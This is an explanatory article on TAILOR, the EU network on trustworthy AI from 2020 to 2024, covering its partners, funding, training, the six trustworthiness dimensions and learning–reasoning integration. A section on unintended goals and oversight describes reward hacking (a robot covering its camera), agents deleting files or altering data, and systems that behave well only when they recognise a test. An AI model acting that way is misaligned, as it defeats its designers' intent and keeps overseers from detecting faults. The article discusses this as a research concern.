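# TAILOR: the EU network of excellence on the foundations of trustworthy AI, 2020–2024

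## What TAILOR was: a European network of research centres

TAILOR was a network of European artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories that ran from September 2020 to August 2024, funded by Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. The name stands for Trustworthy AI through Integrating Learning, Optimisation and Reasoning. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University in Sweden, coordinated the 54 partners in 20 countries, most of them universities and research institutes. About 100 other laboratories took part as network members, outside the funded consortium. The partners held that AI becomes trustworthy (in the EU's definition, lawful, ethical and robust) only if its builders combine machine learning with optimisation and reasoning.

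In EU usage, a network of excellence is a project that links existing research centres through joint research, exchanges and training, without founding a new institute. In its funding call for such networks, *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* (on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects), the European Commission wrote that Europe had many leading AI centres but that "efforts are scattered". It said that groups worked in isolation, duplicated one another's work and lacked the critical mass to compete internationally. The Commission hoped the networks would together act as a "virtual laboratory" through which students, companies and other researchers could find European expertise.

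The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), on its *TAILOR* page, describes machine reasoning, machine learning and optimisation as mostly disjoint communities. The University of Freiburg, one of the partners, calls this surprising, since all three belong to the common mathematical foundations of AI. TAILOR therefore had to connect researchers in different fields as well as laboratories in different places.

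### The ICT-48 call and the four networks

The call, ICT-48, opened on 9 July 2019 and closed on 13 November, according to Cécile Huet's *ROBOTICS & AI in H2020*, a Commission slide deck. The Commission planned to give up to four networks up to €12 million each, €48 million in all, and to spend up to €2 million more on a project to coordinate them.

In return for EU funding, each network had to include industrial research teams, agree on a common research agenda, demonstrate progress on use cases, and set up PhD programmes with companies. It also had to share its tools through the AI-on-Demand platform, an EU website for AI software and data. Applicants had to show that they already had access to the data and computing power their research required. A network could pass on at most 20% of its EU funding to outside parties, or €2.4 million if it received the full €12 million.

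On 19 March 2020, Linköping University (2020) reported which projects the Commission had chosen. Besides TAILOR, the winners were AI4Media, for AI and the media; HumanE-AI-Net, for AI that improves human intelligence; and ELISE, for machine learning. Holger Hoos of Leiden University led the coordinating project, VISION. Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020) presented the whole €50 million as preparation for greater investment later.

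CLAIRE, the organisation in that headline, is a confederation of European AI laboratories, and Hoos was one of its leaders. Its members initiated TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media, three of the four networks. The fourth, ELISE, built on ELLIS, an organisation of machine learning researchers. Aalto University reported that ELISE had received top scores among all the proposals, and took this as evidence that machine learning is at the core of modern AI. TAILOR's founders held that learning would never be sufficient on its own. The four networks of 2020 thus preserved some of the division that the call was supposed to overcome, although TAILOR also had strong machine learning groups, including Freiburg's.

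VISION's task was to keep the four networks in contact. Its report for the last project year, CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI*, lists quarterly meetings of the coordinators, monthly meetings of the project managers, a common visual brand and a prototype of an online map of European AI research and industry. The team also supported a joint research agenda led by TAILOR and ELISE, which was probably the most substantial contact between the two camps. Nearly everything else on the list is a way of organising cooperation, and the team gives no figures for the research that resulted. The report, which runs to August 2024, still begins by stating that the European AI community is fragmented. This is weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the team may have copied the sentence from its proposal.

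### Partners, money and dates

More than 130 universities and organisations applied to join TAILOR. Heintz told Linköping University that the organisers considered quality, tried to cover all the expertise the project needed, and wanted all of Europe to be represented. Many of the groups that did not become partners joined as network members.

The University of Bologna, a partner, publishes the full list. Universities were the largest group, including Oxford, Leuven, Delft, Pisa and Charles University in Prague. The national research organisations included Inria in France, the DFKI in Germany and the CNR in Italy. Eight companies joined: Bosch, Volkswagen, ZF, ABB, Philips, the French electricity company EDF, and the IT firms Engineering and Tieto. The Dutch statistics office and the Luxembourg Institute of Health were also partners. Three of the 20 countries are outside the EU: Switzerland,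 the United Kingdom and Israel.

Accounts of TAILOR give the number of partners as 54, 55 or 58. Bologna's list has 54, including the coordinator, Linköping. The figure of 55 comes from the announcement of March 2020, half a year before the project started. One organisation probably dropped out in between, and several partners' web pages kept the old number. CORDIS shows 58 participants in addition to the coordinator, but five of them are linked third parties, legal entities that do part of the work for a partner but did not sign the grant agreement themselves. Excluding those five and including Linköping gives 54 again.

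The EU contributed €12,000,000, according to Bologna. Split evenly among 54 partners, that would be about €222,000 each, or €55,600 a year over four years, perhaps enough for one junior researcher. The actual split was uneven. CIIRC CTU, an institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague, lists its share as €103,195 on its *TAILOR* page, less than half the average. A grant of that size could pay for meetings, exchanges and some research time, but most of the money for the partners' research salaries and equipment must have come from elsewhere. This matters when judging TAILOR's results, because the project may have funded little of the work behind a paper that carries its name.

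Bologna and the Prague institute both give the original schedule as 36 months, from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2023. The project ran a year longer, and the University of Oxford's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* page and Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *H2020* entry both give its end date as 31 August 2024. The pandemic is the most likely reason for the extension. In the report on the first 18 months, CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, the project team wrote that Covid had stopped people from travelling and that TAILOR had held no in-person project meetings during that time.

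At the time of the selection, Heintz also belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had written the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019. He was therefore leading the technical research on an ideal he had helped define. He also directed the graduate school of WASP, a Swedish research programme on AI and autonomous systems with more than 250 PhD students, and he credited WASP as one reason Sweden could lead a European network. CLAIRE also lists him as president of the Swedish AI Society. The slides in Heintz (2024), *Towards Trustworthy AI*, show that by April 2024 he was also coordinating TrustLLM, a European project to build an open large language model, initially for the Germanic languages.

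### Research programmes and the Connectivity Fund

TAILOR worked through four instruments: a research roadmap, a set of five basic research programmes, a Connectivity Fund for contacts with outside laboratories, and activities for exchange and training within the network.

The five programmes covered trustworthy AI itself, the combination of different AI paradigms and representations, deciding and learning how to act, learning and reasoning in social settings, and automated AI. Each joined researchers from many partners in what the project called a virtual research environment. In the automated AI programme, for example, the University of Freiburg worked on automated machine learning, which is software that chooses a suitable model and its settings for users who have data and a clear target to predict but don't know which neural network to use. The Freiburg group organised four conferences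 and workshops, an online course and an autumn school, with over 2,000 participants altogether. It wrote four papers with other TAILOR partners on reducing the computing power needed for research in the field and speeding up that research with standard benchmarks. A further paper was about using an expert's prior knowledge to give the automatic search a better starting point. The group also reports more than 4,000 downloads of its tools a day.

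The Connectivity Fund paid for research visits and workshops. Any AI researcher living in Europe could apply with a publication record or other proof of activity in the field, a research idea and a letter of invitation from the host. Under the rules in TAILOR's *Visit AI Labs across Europe*, visits had to last from 1 to 12 months and take either someone from outside the network to a TAILOR laboratory or someone from a TAILOR laboratory to one outside. For workshops, the fund paid only participants from outside the network. The organisers hoped above all that young researchers would gain experience and recognition in strong laboratories. They also wanted to bring new expertise into the network and connect it to other European AI initiatives.

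The Connectivity Fund had three application deadlines a year, in March, July and November, according to *Call for applications*, a notice on Futurium, the Commission's discussion platform. The fund seems to have started slowly, since the team remarked at month 18 that it should become more attractive if the pandemic did not return. It closed after a last deadline on 30 April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund* page. That deadline was too late for a long visit before the project ended.

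These rules made the fund a tool for widening the network but did little for ties among the 54 partners. For visits between partners, TAILOR had a Collaboration Exchange Fund. KInIT's *Research Visit at the Eindhoven University of Technology* describes a stay paid for by this second fund. KInIT, an institute in Bratislava, belonged to TAILOR through the Slovak Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Eindhoven was a partner. The visitor joined Joaquin Vanschoren's automated machine learning group to study how data quality affects learning when only a few examples have labels.

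### Summer schools and doctoral training

Work package 9 of the project dealt with collaboration and training. TAILOR's list of the package's outputs shows that the pandemic and later opportunities changed its plans. The first summer school, scheduled for Bologna in spring 2021, took place online on 23 and 24 September instead. It had six presentations on subjects such as fairness, transparency and automated planning, and the recordings are available on AI4Europe's *1st TAILOR Summer School* page. The second school met in person in Barcelona in June 2022, jointly with the Advanced Course on AI, which the European Association for Artificial Intelligence has run since 1985. Membership of the network allowed KInIT, a Slovak centre, to send three PhD students, according to its *Experiences from the Joint EurAI Advanced Course on AI, TAILOR Summer School*.

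The third school was planned for Lancaster, but the organisers instead made it part of a new and much larger event, the European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence (ESSAI), in Ljubljana in 2023. ESSAI (2023) had over 30 courses and tutorials in seven parallel tracks, and its organisers name the TAILOR schools as one of its two immediate predecessors. The third edition of the series, which TAILOR helped to start, took place in 2025, a year after the project's grant ended. It included a course on ethics and law in trustworthy AI, described on KInIT's *ESSAI 2025* page.

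Doctoral training was harder to unify, since each university awards its own degrees. The work package team first surveyed the AI doctorates that partners already offered. In its report, *Deliverable 9.5*, the team argued that a good index of these programmes could encourage students to spend time at other institutions, and discussed a possible joint TAILOR curriculum. TAILOR also reports a small technical contribution to teaching, a workflow built by Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach of the University of Bristol. It turns a single source text into a document, slides and a computational notebook, so lecturers need not maintain three versions.

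All four ICT-48 networks and VISION together founded a larger venture in the same field, the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), to support PhD-level teaching in AI across Europe and attract doctoral talent. AIDA fits the original purpose of the call unusually well, because no single network could have covered the whole subject.

### Publications and collaboration

By the end of February 2022, month 18 of the project, TAILOR had produced more than 100 scientific articles, according to CORDIS. More than 50 had appeared in venues the team rated A-level, and more than 14 had authors from two or more partners. The team had also organised or co-organised at least five conferences.

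About one article in seven was written jointly by at least two partners, though the ratios are rough because all three publication figures are lower bounds. That is a modest share for a project whose main purpose was collaboration. Each of the other articles came from a single partner, which might well have written it without TAILOR.

This is partly because the partners could not meet, and because papers published within 18 months of a project's start often rest on earlier work. The count also misses some cooperation, since it excludes papers by one partner and an outside network member, and papers by two laboratories of the same partner. Some partners were very large; the French CNRS, for example, runs laboratories all over the country. The main problem is that the figures lack a baseline. Fourteen joint papers would be a success if the same 54 organisations had written five in the 18 months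 before TAILOR, but a disappointment if they had written 20.

The University of Freiburg gives a later total of "190 + publications" on an undated page. It does not count joint papers separately, so the total does not show whether their share rose once people could travel again.

Publications also don't reflect everything a network does. At TAILOR's fourth conference, "Trustworthy AI from Lab to market", held in Lisbon in June 2024, a group from Athens presented a system in which several language model agents help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. According to IMU's *Presentation at Trustworthy AI conference* (2024), two other EU projects, Themis 5.0 and Faith, funded the research. TAILOR provided the meeting, which would not appear in a count of its articles.

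## Trustworthy AI: the definition and the six dimensions

TAILOR took its concept of trustworthy AI from the ethics guidelines that the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019. The group had published a draft the previous December and received more than 500 comments on it. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable laws, and ethical AI respects ethical principles and values. Robust AI avoids unintended harm, whether from a technical fault or from the social setting in which people use it.

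TAILOR's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* explains that a system needs all three properties at once. The experts said little about the law because they assumed that developers would obey it. For the other two properties, they derived seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means openness about what a system does and why. In July 2020, after a trial with outside organisations, they turned the requirements into ALTAI, a checklist for developers and users of AI to assess their own systems.

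TAILOR worked with six dimensions of trustworthiness instead of the seven requirements. The notice of the project's selection from CLAIRE already lists all six.

| Requirement of 2019 | Closest TAILOR dimension | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | Missing from the six |
| Technical robustness and safety | Safety and robustness | Reproducibility moves to accountability |
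| Privacy and data governance | Privacy | Little on data quality and access |
| Transparency | Explainability | Little on traceability, or on telling people that they are dealing with an AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness, equity and justice | Little on access for disabled people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability | Energy and emissions, with little on society and democracy |
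| Accountability | Accountability and reproducibility | Gains reproducibility |

Most of the changes narrow a requirement to the part that computer scientists can work on. The omission of human oversight is harder to explain. In TAILOR's *Strategic Research and Innovation Roadmap*, the partners list all seven requirements and say they will discuss them in turn, but then discuss only six dimensions and don't say why. Perhaps they thought oversight depends mostly on how an organisation arranges its work, which the designer of an algorithm can't control. They did write, under explainability, that humans should keep ultimate responsibility for decisions.

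### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the user's attitude toward a system, as distinct from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself. The roadmap takes its definition of trust from research on people and robots, which describes trust as "a multidimensional psychological attitude" made up of beliefs and expectations about someone or something. People form this attitude through experience, in situations that involve uncertainty and risk.

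People's trust in an AI system does not always match its trustworthiness. A radiologist may rely on a program that misses tumours, or ignore one that finds them. The TAILOR partners concede that trust is often irrational, and focus their research on the system. This seems right, because a company can raise its users' trust with a friendly interface or a plausible explanation without making the system more reliable.

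### The Handbook of Trustworthy AI

Besides the roadmap, TAILOR's main text on the subject is the Handbook of Trustworthy AI, an online encyclopedia for students, researchers and non-experts. Umberto Straccia and Francesca Pratesi of the CNR, the Italian research council, coordinated it, according to KInIT's *TAILOR Handbook*. In CORDIS's *Paving the way for AI we can trust*, Pratesi says the field lacked common terms and definitions, and the team wanted to create a common language.

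A typical chapter opens with a short definition, explains why the problem matters, and lists guidelines, software and further reading. Separate entries cover single terms, such as data poisoning or k-anonymity, and list the researchers who wrote them. An alphabetical index links the chapters and entries. The network also made a series of short videos from the main chapters, according to AIoD's *Video Series* (2023).

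The first of two versions of TAILOR's *Handbook on Trustworthy AI* was due in June 2022 and has one chapter for each of the six dimensions. For the second version, due in June 2024, the editors rearranged the chapters to follow the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines and added a chapter on human agency and oversight. TAILOR acknowledges on the handbook's front page that its emphasis still differs from that of the guidelines. For example, the handbook covers privacy more than data governance.

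The Handbook is a reference work, and its contributors adapted much of it from earlier publications. The safety chapter, for instance, reworks a 2019 survey by Huáscar Espinoza and colleagues. The Handbook's value depends on whether it settles what the terms mean, which it does unevenly.

### Explainability

An explainable system can give reasons for its results that people understand. Deep neural networks don't do this by themselves, because they compute each result from a huge number of parameters, few of which mean anything to a human.

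One remedy is explanation by design, where the developer chooses a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. The other is explanation after the fact, where the developer keeps the opaque model and builds an explanation of it. TAILOR's *Explainable AI* groups these explanations by what they explain: the logic of the whole model, the reasons for one result, or how the model's behaviour changes with its input. To explain the whole model, a developer can train a simple model to imitate it. To explain one result, a bank could use a counterfactual explanation, telling a rejected applicant that an income €200 a month higher would have led to a loan.

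The weakness of after-the-fact explanations is that the imitation may differ from the original. Fidelity, one of the measures in the roadmap, is how closely the two match. If a decision tree gives the same answer as the network in 95% of cases, it misdescribes the network in at least one case in 20, and these may be the unusual cases for which people most want an explanation. A readable model avoids this problem but may be less accurate. The partners wanted research into models that are both readable and accurate.

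They also wanted more work on causes. Most supervised learning finds only correlations, so even a perfectly faithful explanation may tell a patient which symptoms were associated with a diagnosis but not what to change to get better.

### Safety and robustness

In TAILOR's *Safety and Robustness*, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define safety as the extent to which a system does its job without causing physical or psychological harm, especially to people. A robust system stays safe, and if possible useful, under harsh conditions such as errors, attacks and unfamiliar situations.

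Engineers normally check a system through verification, which produces evidence that it meets its written requirements, and validation, which produces evidence that it behaves as expected. Machine learning makes verification difficult because the requirements are often not fully written down. Developers instead supply examples or a reward, which define the system's task only implicitly. A model can also pass every test and fail later because the world has changed since the developers collected the data, which is known as distributional shift.

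Calibration is a more modest goal. When a calibrated model gives patients an 80% chance of pneumonia, about 80% of them have it. The model still makes mistakes, but users know how often to expect them. In a tutorial at the European Conference on AI, Vischia (2025) recommends combining calibrated models with conformal intervals and a filter for inputs unlike the training data. Conformal intervals are ranges that contain the true value with a frequency chosen in advance. Together, these methods can determine when to alert a nurse to judge the case.

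Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If 10% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a model that gives every patient a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients who have pneumonia from those who don't. A model calibrated at one hospital also may not be calibrated at another with different patients.

### Fairness

A discrimination audit compares a system's decisions across social groups. Suppose a bank's model accepts 60% of men and 45% of women. The audit finds a gap of 15 percentage points but not its cause. The gap may shrink when the auditor compares only applicants with equal incomes. But if women earn less because of discrimination elsewhere, this adjustment hides part of the injustice. The roadmap's partners therefore warn against relying on correlations and call for causal analysis.

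Salvatore Ruggieri, who wrote TAILOR's *Fairness, Equity, and Justice by Design*, counts more than 20 definitions of fairness in computer science. Developers can enforce the definition they choose by cleaning the training data, adding a fairness term to the quantity the algorithm optimises, altering the finished model, or correcting its predictions as it makes them. Correcting predictions also works for old software that nobody can retrain.

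Ruggieri notes that optimising for accuracy favours large groups over small ones, since errors on a small group hardly affect the average. However, *Use Cases Overview*, from the EU fairness-tools project AEQUITAS, reports measurable gains in fairness with no loss of performance in one set of trials. This result shows that fairness and accuracy don't always conflict, but not how often developers can achieve both.

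### Accountability and reproducibility

Accountability concerns who answers for a system's effects. The roadmap describes an "accountability gap" where nobody can attribute a harm to a particular person or group. It offers no measure for it, and much of its accountability section is about reducing bias, which also belongs under fairness.

Reproducibility is easier to define, and the roadmap separates three levels of it:

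- Reproducibility of methods means that other researchers can repeat the procedure as exactly as possible, with the same data and tools, and get the same results.
- Reproducibility of results means that a new study with the same methods produces results that support the original ones.
- Reproducibility of inference means that researchers reach similar conclusions from an independent replication or from a new analysis of the original study.

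A study can be reproducible at one level and not at another. If a team shares its code and data, anyone can regenerate its figures, but any flaw in the data will reappear each time. Pairing reproducibility with accountability makes some sense, because an investigator who can't recreate a failure will struggle to work out who caused it, although a reproducible system may still have nobody who is accountable for it.

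### Privacy

Removing names from a dataset is not enough to make it anonymous, because someone who knows a neighbour's age, postcode and sex may still find the neighbour's record. TAILOR's *Respect for Privacy* therefore distinguishes pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, from anonymisation, which should remove the link between the data and the person.

The best-known ways to anonymise data are k-anonymity and differential privacy. Under k-anonymity, each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others in the dataset. This can fail if all k have the same disease, because a neighbour who can place someone in that group learns the diagnosis without finding the exact record. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result. For two datasets that differ in one record, the probability of any given set of results may differ by a factor of at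 most e^ε, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. Both models impose a condition before anyone releases the data, so a separate test for leaks afterwards may be unnecessary, as *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) explains.

Trained models can leak information too. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a certain person's record. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, and the attacker looks for that difference. If the model was trained only on patients with HIV, a successful attack reveals that the person has HIV. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) states that differential privacy with a small ε, such as one below 1, gives a strong guarantee against these attacks even if the attacker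 already knows every other record.

### Sustainability

AI can help the environment, for example by improving wind power forecasts, but it can also damage it. TAILOR's chapter *Societal and Environmental Wellbeing* therefore distinguishes AI for sustainability from the sustainability of AI. Its second version also has entries on jobs, propaganda and emotional attachment to chatbots.

Energy is the obvious thing to measure, but methods meant to save it can sometimes increase its use. One method in the Handbook is to run a processor at a lower frequency, which reduces its power use but lengthens the job. If power falls by 30% and the job takes 25% longer, energy use falls by 12.5%. If the job takes 50% longer, energy use rises by 5%. The roadmap also recommends compressing models and training with less data. But TAILOR's partners also wanted much larger computing facilities for European researchers,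 so greater efficiency would not necessarily have reduced total energy use.

Systems remain difficult to compare. *Green AI* (2025), a review of the field, finds that cloud companies' reporting tools differ and often omit water use and effects elsewhere in the supply chain.

### A conflict between privacy and fairness

The dimensions can conflict even in a simple case. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of patients in two ethnic groups, one of 950 and one of 50. To protect the patients' privacy, it adds random noise to each count. The size of the noise determines how much privacy they get, as GovTech Singapore's *Introduction & Core Concepts* explains.

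The hospital draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice for differential privacy, with a scale of 5, so each count is off by 5 patients on average. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by 1, and dividing this change by the scale gives ε = 1/5 = 0.2. The presence of any one patient can then change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22, which is strong protection and the same for every patient.

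The loss of accuracy is proportionally greater for the small group. An error of 5 patients is about 0.5% of the large group and 10% of the small one. About one time in 20, the error exceeds 15 patients, which is 1.6% of the large group and 30% of the small one.

This also makes a discrimination audit harder. Suppose the hospital publishes, with the same noise, how many patients in each group received a certain treatment. If the minority's treatment rate is ten percentage points too low, five patients missed out on it. The average error is also five patients, so an auditor could easily overlook the problem.

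The hospital could add less noise to the small group's statistics. Reducing the group's average error to 0.5% as well would require a noise scale of about 0.26, which makes ε about 3.8. One patient's presence could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 45. The minority would get accurate statistics but much weaker privacy. Neither differential privacy nor any definition of fairness determines which option the hospital should choose.

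### Is the concept too vague?

At TAILOR's workshops with industry and government, transport experts called the concept of trustworthy AI difficult to grasp. Public-sector experts still considered the 2019 requirements valid, but wanted clearer definitions of them and of trustworthy AI in general.

The Handbook's privacy chapter describes anonymisation as a process that removes any possibility of identifying a person. But TAILOR's *Data Anonymization (and Pseudonymization)* describes a person as anonymous if it is "reasonably hard" to connect the data to them, and what is reasonable depends on the context. A dataset could easily meet the second definition without meeting the first.

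Another objection is that a list of good properties gives no guidance on how much of one to give up for another. The experts of 2019 knew this. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) notes that the final guidelines have more on competing requirements than the draft. The final guidelines list trade-offs under accountability. But for tensions between lawfulness, ethics and robustness, the Handbook's summary has only the advice that society should try to align them, which would not help the hospital decide how much noise to add.

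For each dimension, TAILOR's partners wanted methods to assess whether an existing system complies with the guidelines, to repair it if it doesn't, and to design new systems that comply from the start. This approach suits privacy, because an engineer can calculate ε for a planned release, add noise if ε is too high, and build a publishing system that never exceeds the limit. For accountability, it stalls at the assessment because there is no agreed measure. The partners more or less admitted this when they made methods for measuring trustworthiness a short-term research goal.

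Official standards could supply some of the missing tests. In its guide to the AI Act, AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, cites a draft European standard on accuracy and robustness. The agency was still waiting for approved standards when it issued the guide.

The programme doesn't resolve the trade-offs between dimensions, because improving one can worsen another, as the hospital's noise does. There is probably no general rule for weighing one dimension against another. A hospital and a film recommendation service should weigh privacy differently, and the decision belongs to people who are accountable for it. Researchers can calculate how much each option worsens the other dimensions, and the roadmap calls for studies of how noise affects accuracy, fairness and the clarity of results. The concept is therefore usable as a checklist, but a certificate of "trustworthiness" would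 mean little without the underlying figures.

### Unintended goals and human oversight

Research on AI alignment aims to make systems pursue what people intend. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification. TAILOR's dimensions cover robustness directly and much of assurance (the ability to understand and check a system) through explainability and verification. No dimension is dedicated to specification, which means giving a system the right goal.

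The Handbook goes further than the roadmap here. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues include alignment among the main terms of their safety chapter, and split it into the question of which values AI should have and the technical question of how to instil them. They also discuss negative side effects, which occur because nobody can write down everything a system should not do. They mention existential risk and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't want. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its camera if it is rewarded for seeing no dirt.

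This case is a problem for their definition of reliability, which says that a reliable system behaves as its designers intended and also follows the specifications it was programmed to carry out. The robot with the covered camera follows its specification but defeats the intention behind it. Much of alignment research is about this gap between specification and intention, which ordinary verification can't detect because it compares a system only with its stated requirements.

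Human oversight might catch what the specification missed, so its absence from the six dimensions is more serious than it probably seemed in 2020. TAILOR's *Human Agency and Oversight*, a chapter the editors added later, describes three arrangements. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision, a human on the loop takes part in the design and monitors the system in operation, and a human in command decides whether and how to use the system at all. The chapter notes that intervening in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that its contributors know of no software framework that supports human oversight.

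Since then, oversight has become a research field of its own. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) calls it a key safeguard against malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights. Goldenfein is more sceptical in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (2026). He argues that it is unclear what the overseer should achieve, and that the benefits usually cited to justify oversight, such as better performance and clearer responsibility, are hard to demonstrate.

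AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the problem more urgent. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A user who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to reach it, and the agent's actions can depart from what the user wanted. It may delete files or alter data, and because it works quickly across many systems, a small mistake can spread before anyone notices. Passi and Singh conclude that a human in the loop is not enough.

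Capable agents pose a further difficulty for TAILOR's programme of assessing, repairing and designing, because an assessment is useful only if a system behaves in the test as it will in use. A system that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently elsewhere, and its developers would then not see what needed repair. The Handbook recommends monitoring systems while they run, with a way to return them to a safe state, but its safety chapter doesn't discuss systems that behave differently because they recognise a test.

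## Combining learning, optimisation and reasoning

TAILOR's name refers to three methods. Machine learning fits a model to data, optimisation searches for the best choice under constraints, and reasoning draws conclusions from explicit knowledge. In their report on CORDIS, the partners wrote that trustworthiness "can only be achieved" by integrating all three.

TAILOR's researchers argued that a trustworthy system needs learning, optimisation and reasoning, because trust requires guarantees and explanations that learning from data alone does not supply. Reasoning and optimisation can supply them, but can't by themselves recognise a tumour in a scan or cope with messy hospital records.

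### Does the argument work?

People can trust something without guarantees or explanations if they have long experience of its effects. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked. Testing can give similar evidence about an AI system, but the number of tests needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, the number rises to about 3 million. The trials must also resemble the situations the system will later face. Guarantees therefore matter most where failures are rare but serious.

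In the project description that Leiden University publishes, the partners object that there is not always enough data to learn from, and that learning produces only black-box models with little or no explanation. The second objection is too broad. It fits deep neural networks, but decision trees are also learned from data, and people can read them. The partners' argument about guarantees is stronger. TAILOR argued that covering every eventuality in training is "ultimately impossible", so a good test score does not show what a system will do in cases nobody thought of.

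The limits of reasoning are the least controversial part of the case for combining it with learning and optimisation. According to the Leiden description, knowledge is hard to represent and even harder to acquire. For example, nobody has managed to write rules that identify a tumour from the brightness of individual pixels.

Even if trustworthy AI needs learning, optimisation and reasoning, a system that combines them may still be unreliable. Suppose a neural network reads ten facts from a patient's file, each correctly 95% of the time, and a logic program draws a conclusion that depends on all ten. If the errors are independent, the network gets all ten facts right only about 60% of the time. The logic program reasons correctly from the facts it receives, but it can't correct the network's errors.

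By April 2024, Heintz had softened the thesis in his slides, writing that trustworthy AI "will most likely require" integrating learning with reasoning. Four of TAILOR's five research programmes explored ways to do this.

### Integrating representations

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which store what they have learned as numbers, with logic programs, which work with symbols and rules. In the roadmap, TAILOR's partners named three promising kinds of system: neural networks that use logical rules as background knowledge, systems that join learning to constraint solvers, and systems that build knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) from text. They did not know whether the neural and symbolic parts could share one representation or should each keep their own.

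Developers can teach a network a rule by penalising it for breaking the rule. Suppose a network classifies a traffic light that is always either red or green. It gives a probability of 0.8 for red and, separately, 0.4 for green. If the two are treated as independent, the probability that exactly one is true is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The penalty, known as semantic loss, is the negative logarithm of this number, about 0.58. If the network's outputs change to 0.95 and 0.05, the penalty falls to about 0.10. Training on the penalty makes violations less likely but doesn't exclude them. The developer can exclude them by forcing the program to choose one colour, though it may still choose the wrong one.

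Rules can also hide errors. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and is trained only on whether they are equal. If it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it still answers correctly every time. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), which grew out of a CNRS workshop that October, cites work on analysing and mitigating such shortcuts. They are awkward for TAILOR's thesis because the partners expected integration to make models easier to explain, and an explanation based on this network's symbols would be wrong despite its correct answers.

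### Joining prediction to optimisation

The roadmap's partners wanted solvers and learners to be tightly integrated, and a choice between two routes shows why. The first route takes 10 minutes and the second takes 12. Model A predicts 14 and 16 minutes, and model B predicts 11.5 and 11. Model B's predictions are more accurate, but a solver that used them to find the fastest route would choose the slower one.

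| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Average error | Route chosen | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True time | 10 | 12 | | | |
| Model A | 14 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 11.5 | 11 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |

Model B's predictions are much closer on average, but they lead the optimiser to choose the slower route. Model A's predictions are off by four minutes on both routes, and these errors cancel when the optimiser compares the routes. A developer who trains the model first and adds the optimiser later would prefer Model B because its average error is smaller.

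In "smart predict and optimise", the developer instead trains the model on the quality of the decision. The obvious measure is the time lost, but it is hard to train on. If model B's prediction for the first route improves from 11.5 to 11.2 minutes, the model still chooses the second route and loses two minutes, so the training algorithm receives no signal that the change helped.

Researchers therefore use smoother substitutes, such as the SPO+ loss. For two routes, this loss equals the true difference in time minus twice the predicted difference, or zero if the result is negative. Model A correctly predicts the difference of 2 minutes, so its loss is zero. Model B predicts a difference of −0.5, so its loss is 2 + 1 = 3. The improvement to 11.2 minutes reduces the loss to 2.4, so the algorithm can detect that the change was in the right direction.

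This method reduces trustworthiness because a model trained for one decision can mislead people who use its predictions for another. Model A predicts 14 minutes for a journey that takes 10. If someone adds a train that always takes 13 minutes, a driver relying on A would take the train, which is three minutes slower than the best route. A driver relying on B would lose only two minutes.

### Deciding and learning how to act

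TAILOR's second technical programme was about agents that plan and carry out actions. The partners warned that such agents could get out of control, and wanted to limit them through human specifications, oversight and formal verification. They also proposed "adjustable autonomy", where an agent judges whether to decide alone or ask for help. For example, a robot that can't press a lift button might ask a person to do it. The partners also wanted agents to ask for supervision when they are able to do something but consider it ethically questionable.

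*Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning*, by Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp, is probably the clearest example of the integration TAILOR wanted. It won a distinguished paper award in 2021 at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. The paper is about dead ends, situations from which an agent can no longer reach its goal. In one test problem, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up single-use spanners, and has to tighten nuts at the end. If it leaves too many spanners behind, it can't go back for them.

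The researchers generated small versions of six such problems, explored every reachable situation and labelled each as solvable or unsolvable. Three algorithms used these labelled examples to learn logical formulas for recognising dead ends. Two used an optimiser to find the simplest suitable formula, and the third built a decision tree. The researchers then tested the formulas on situations from other small versions of the same problems.

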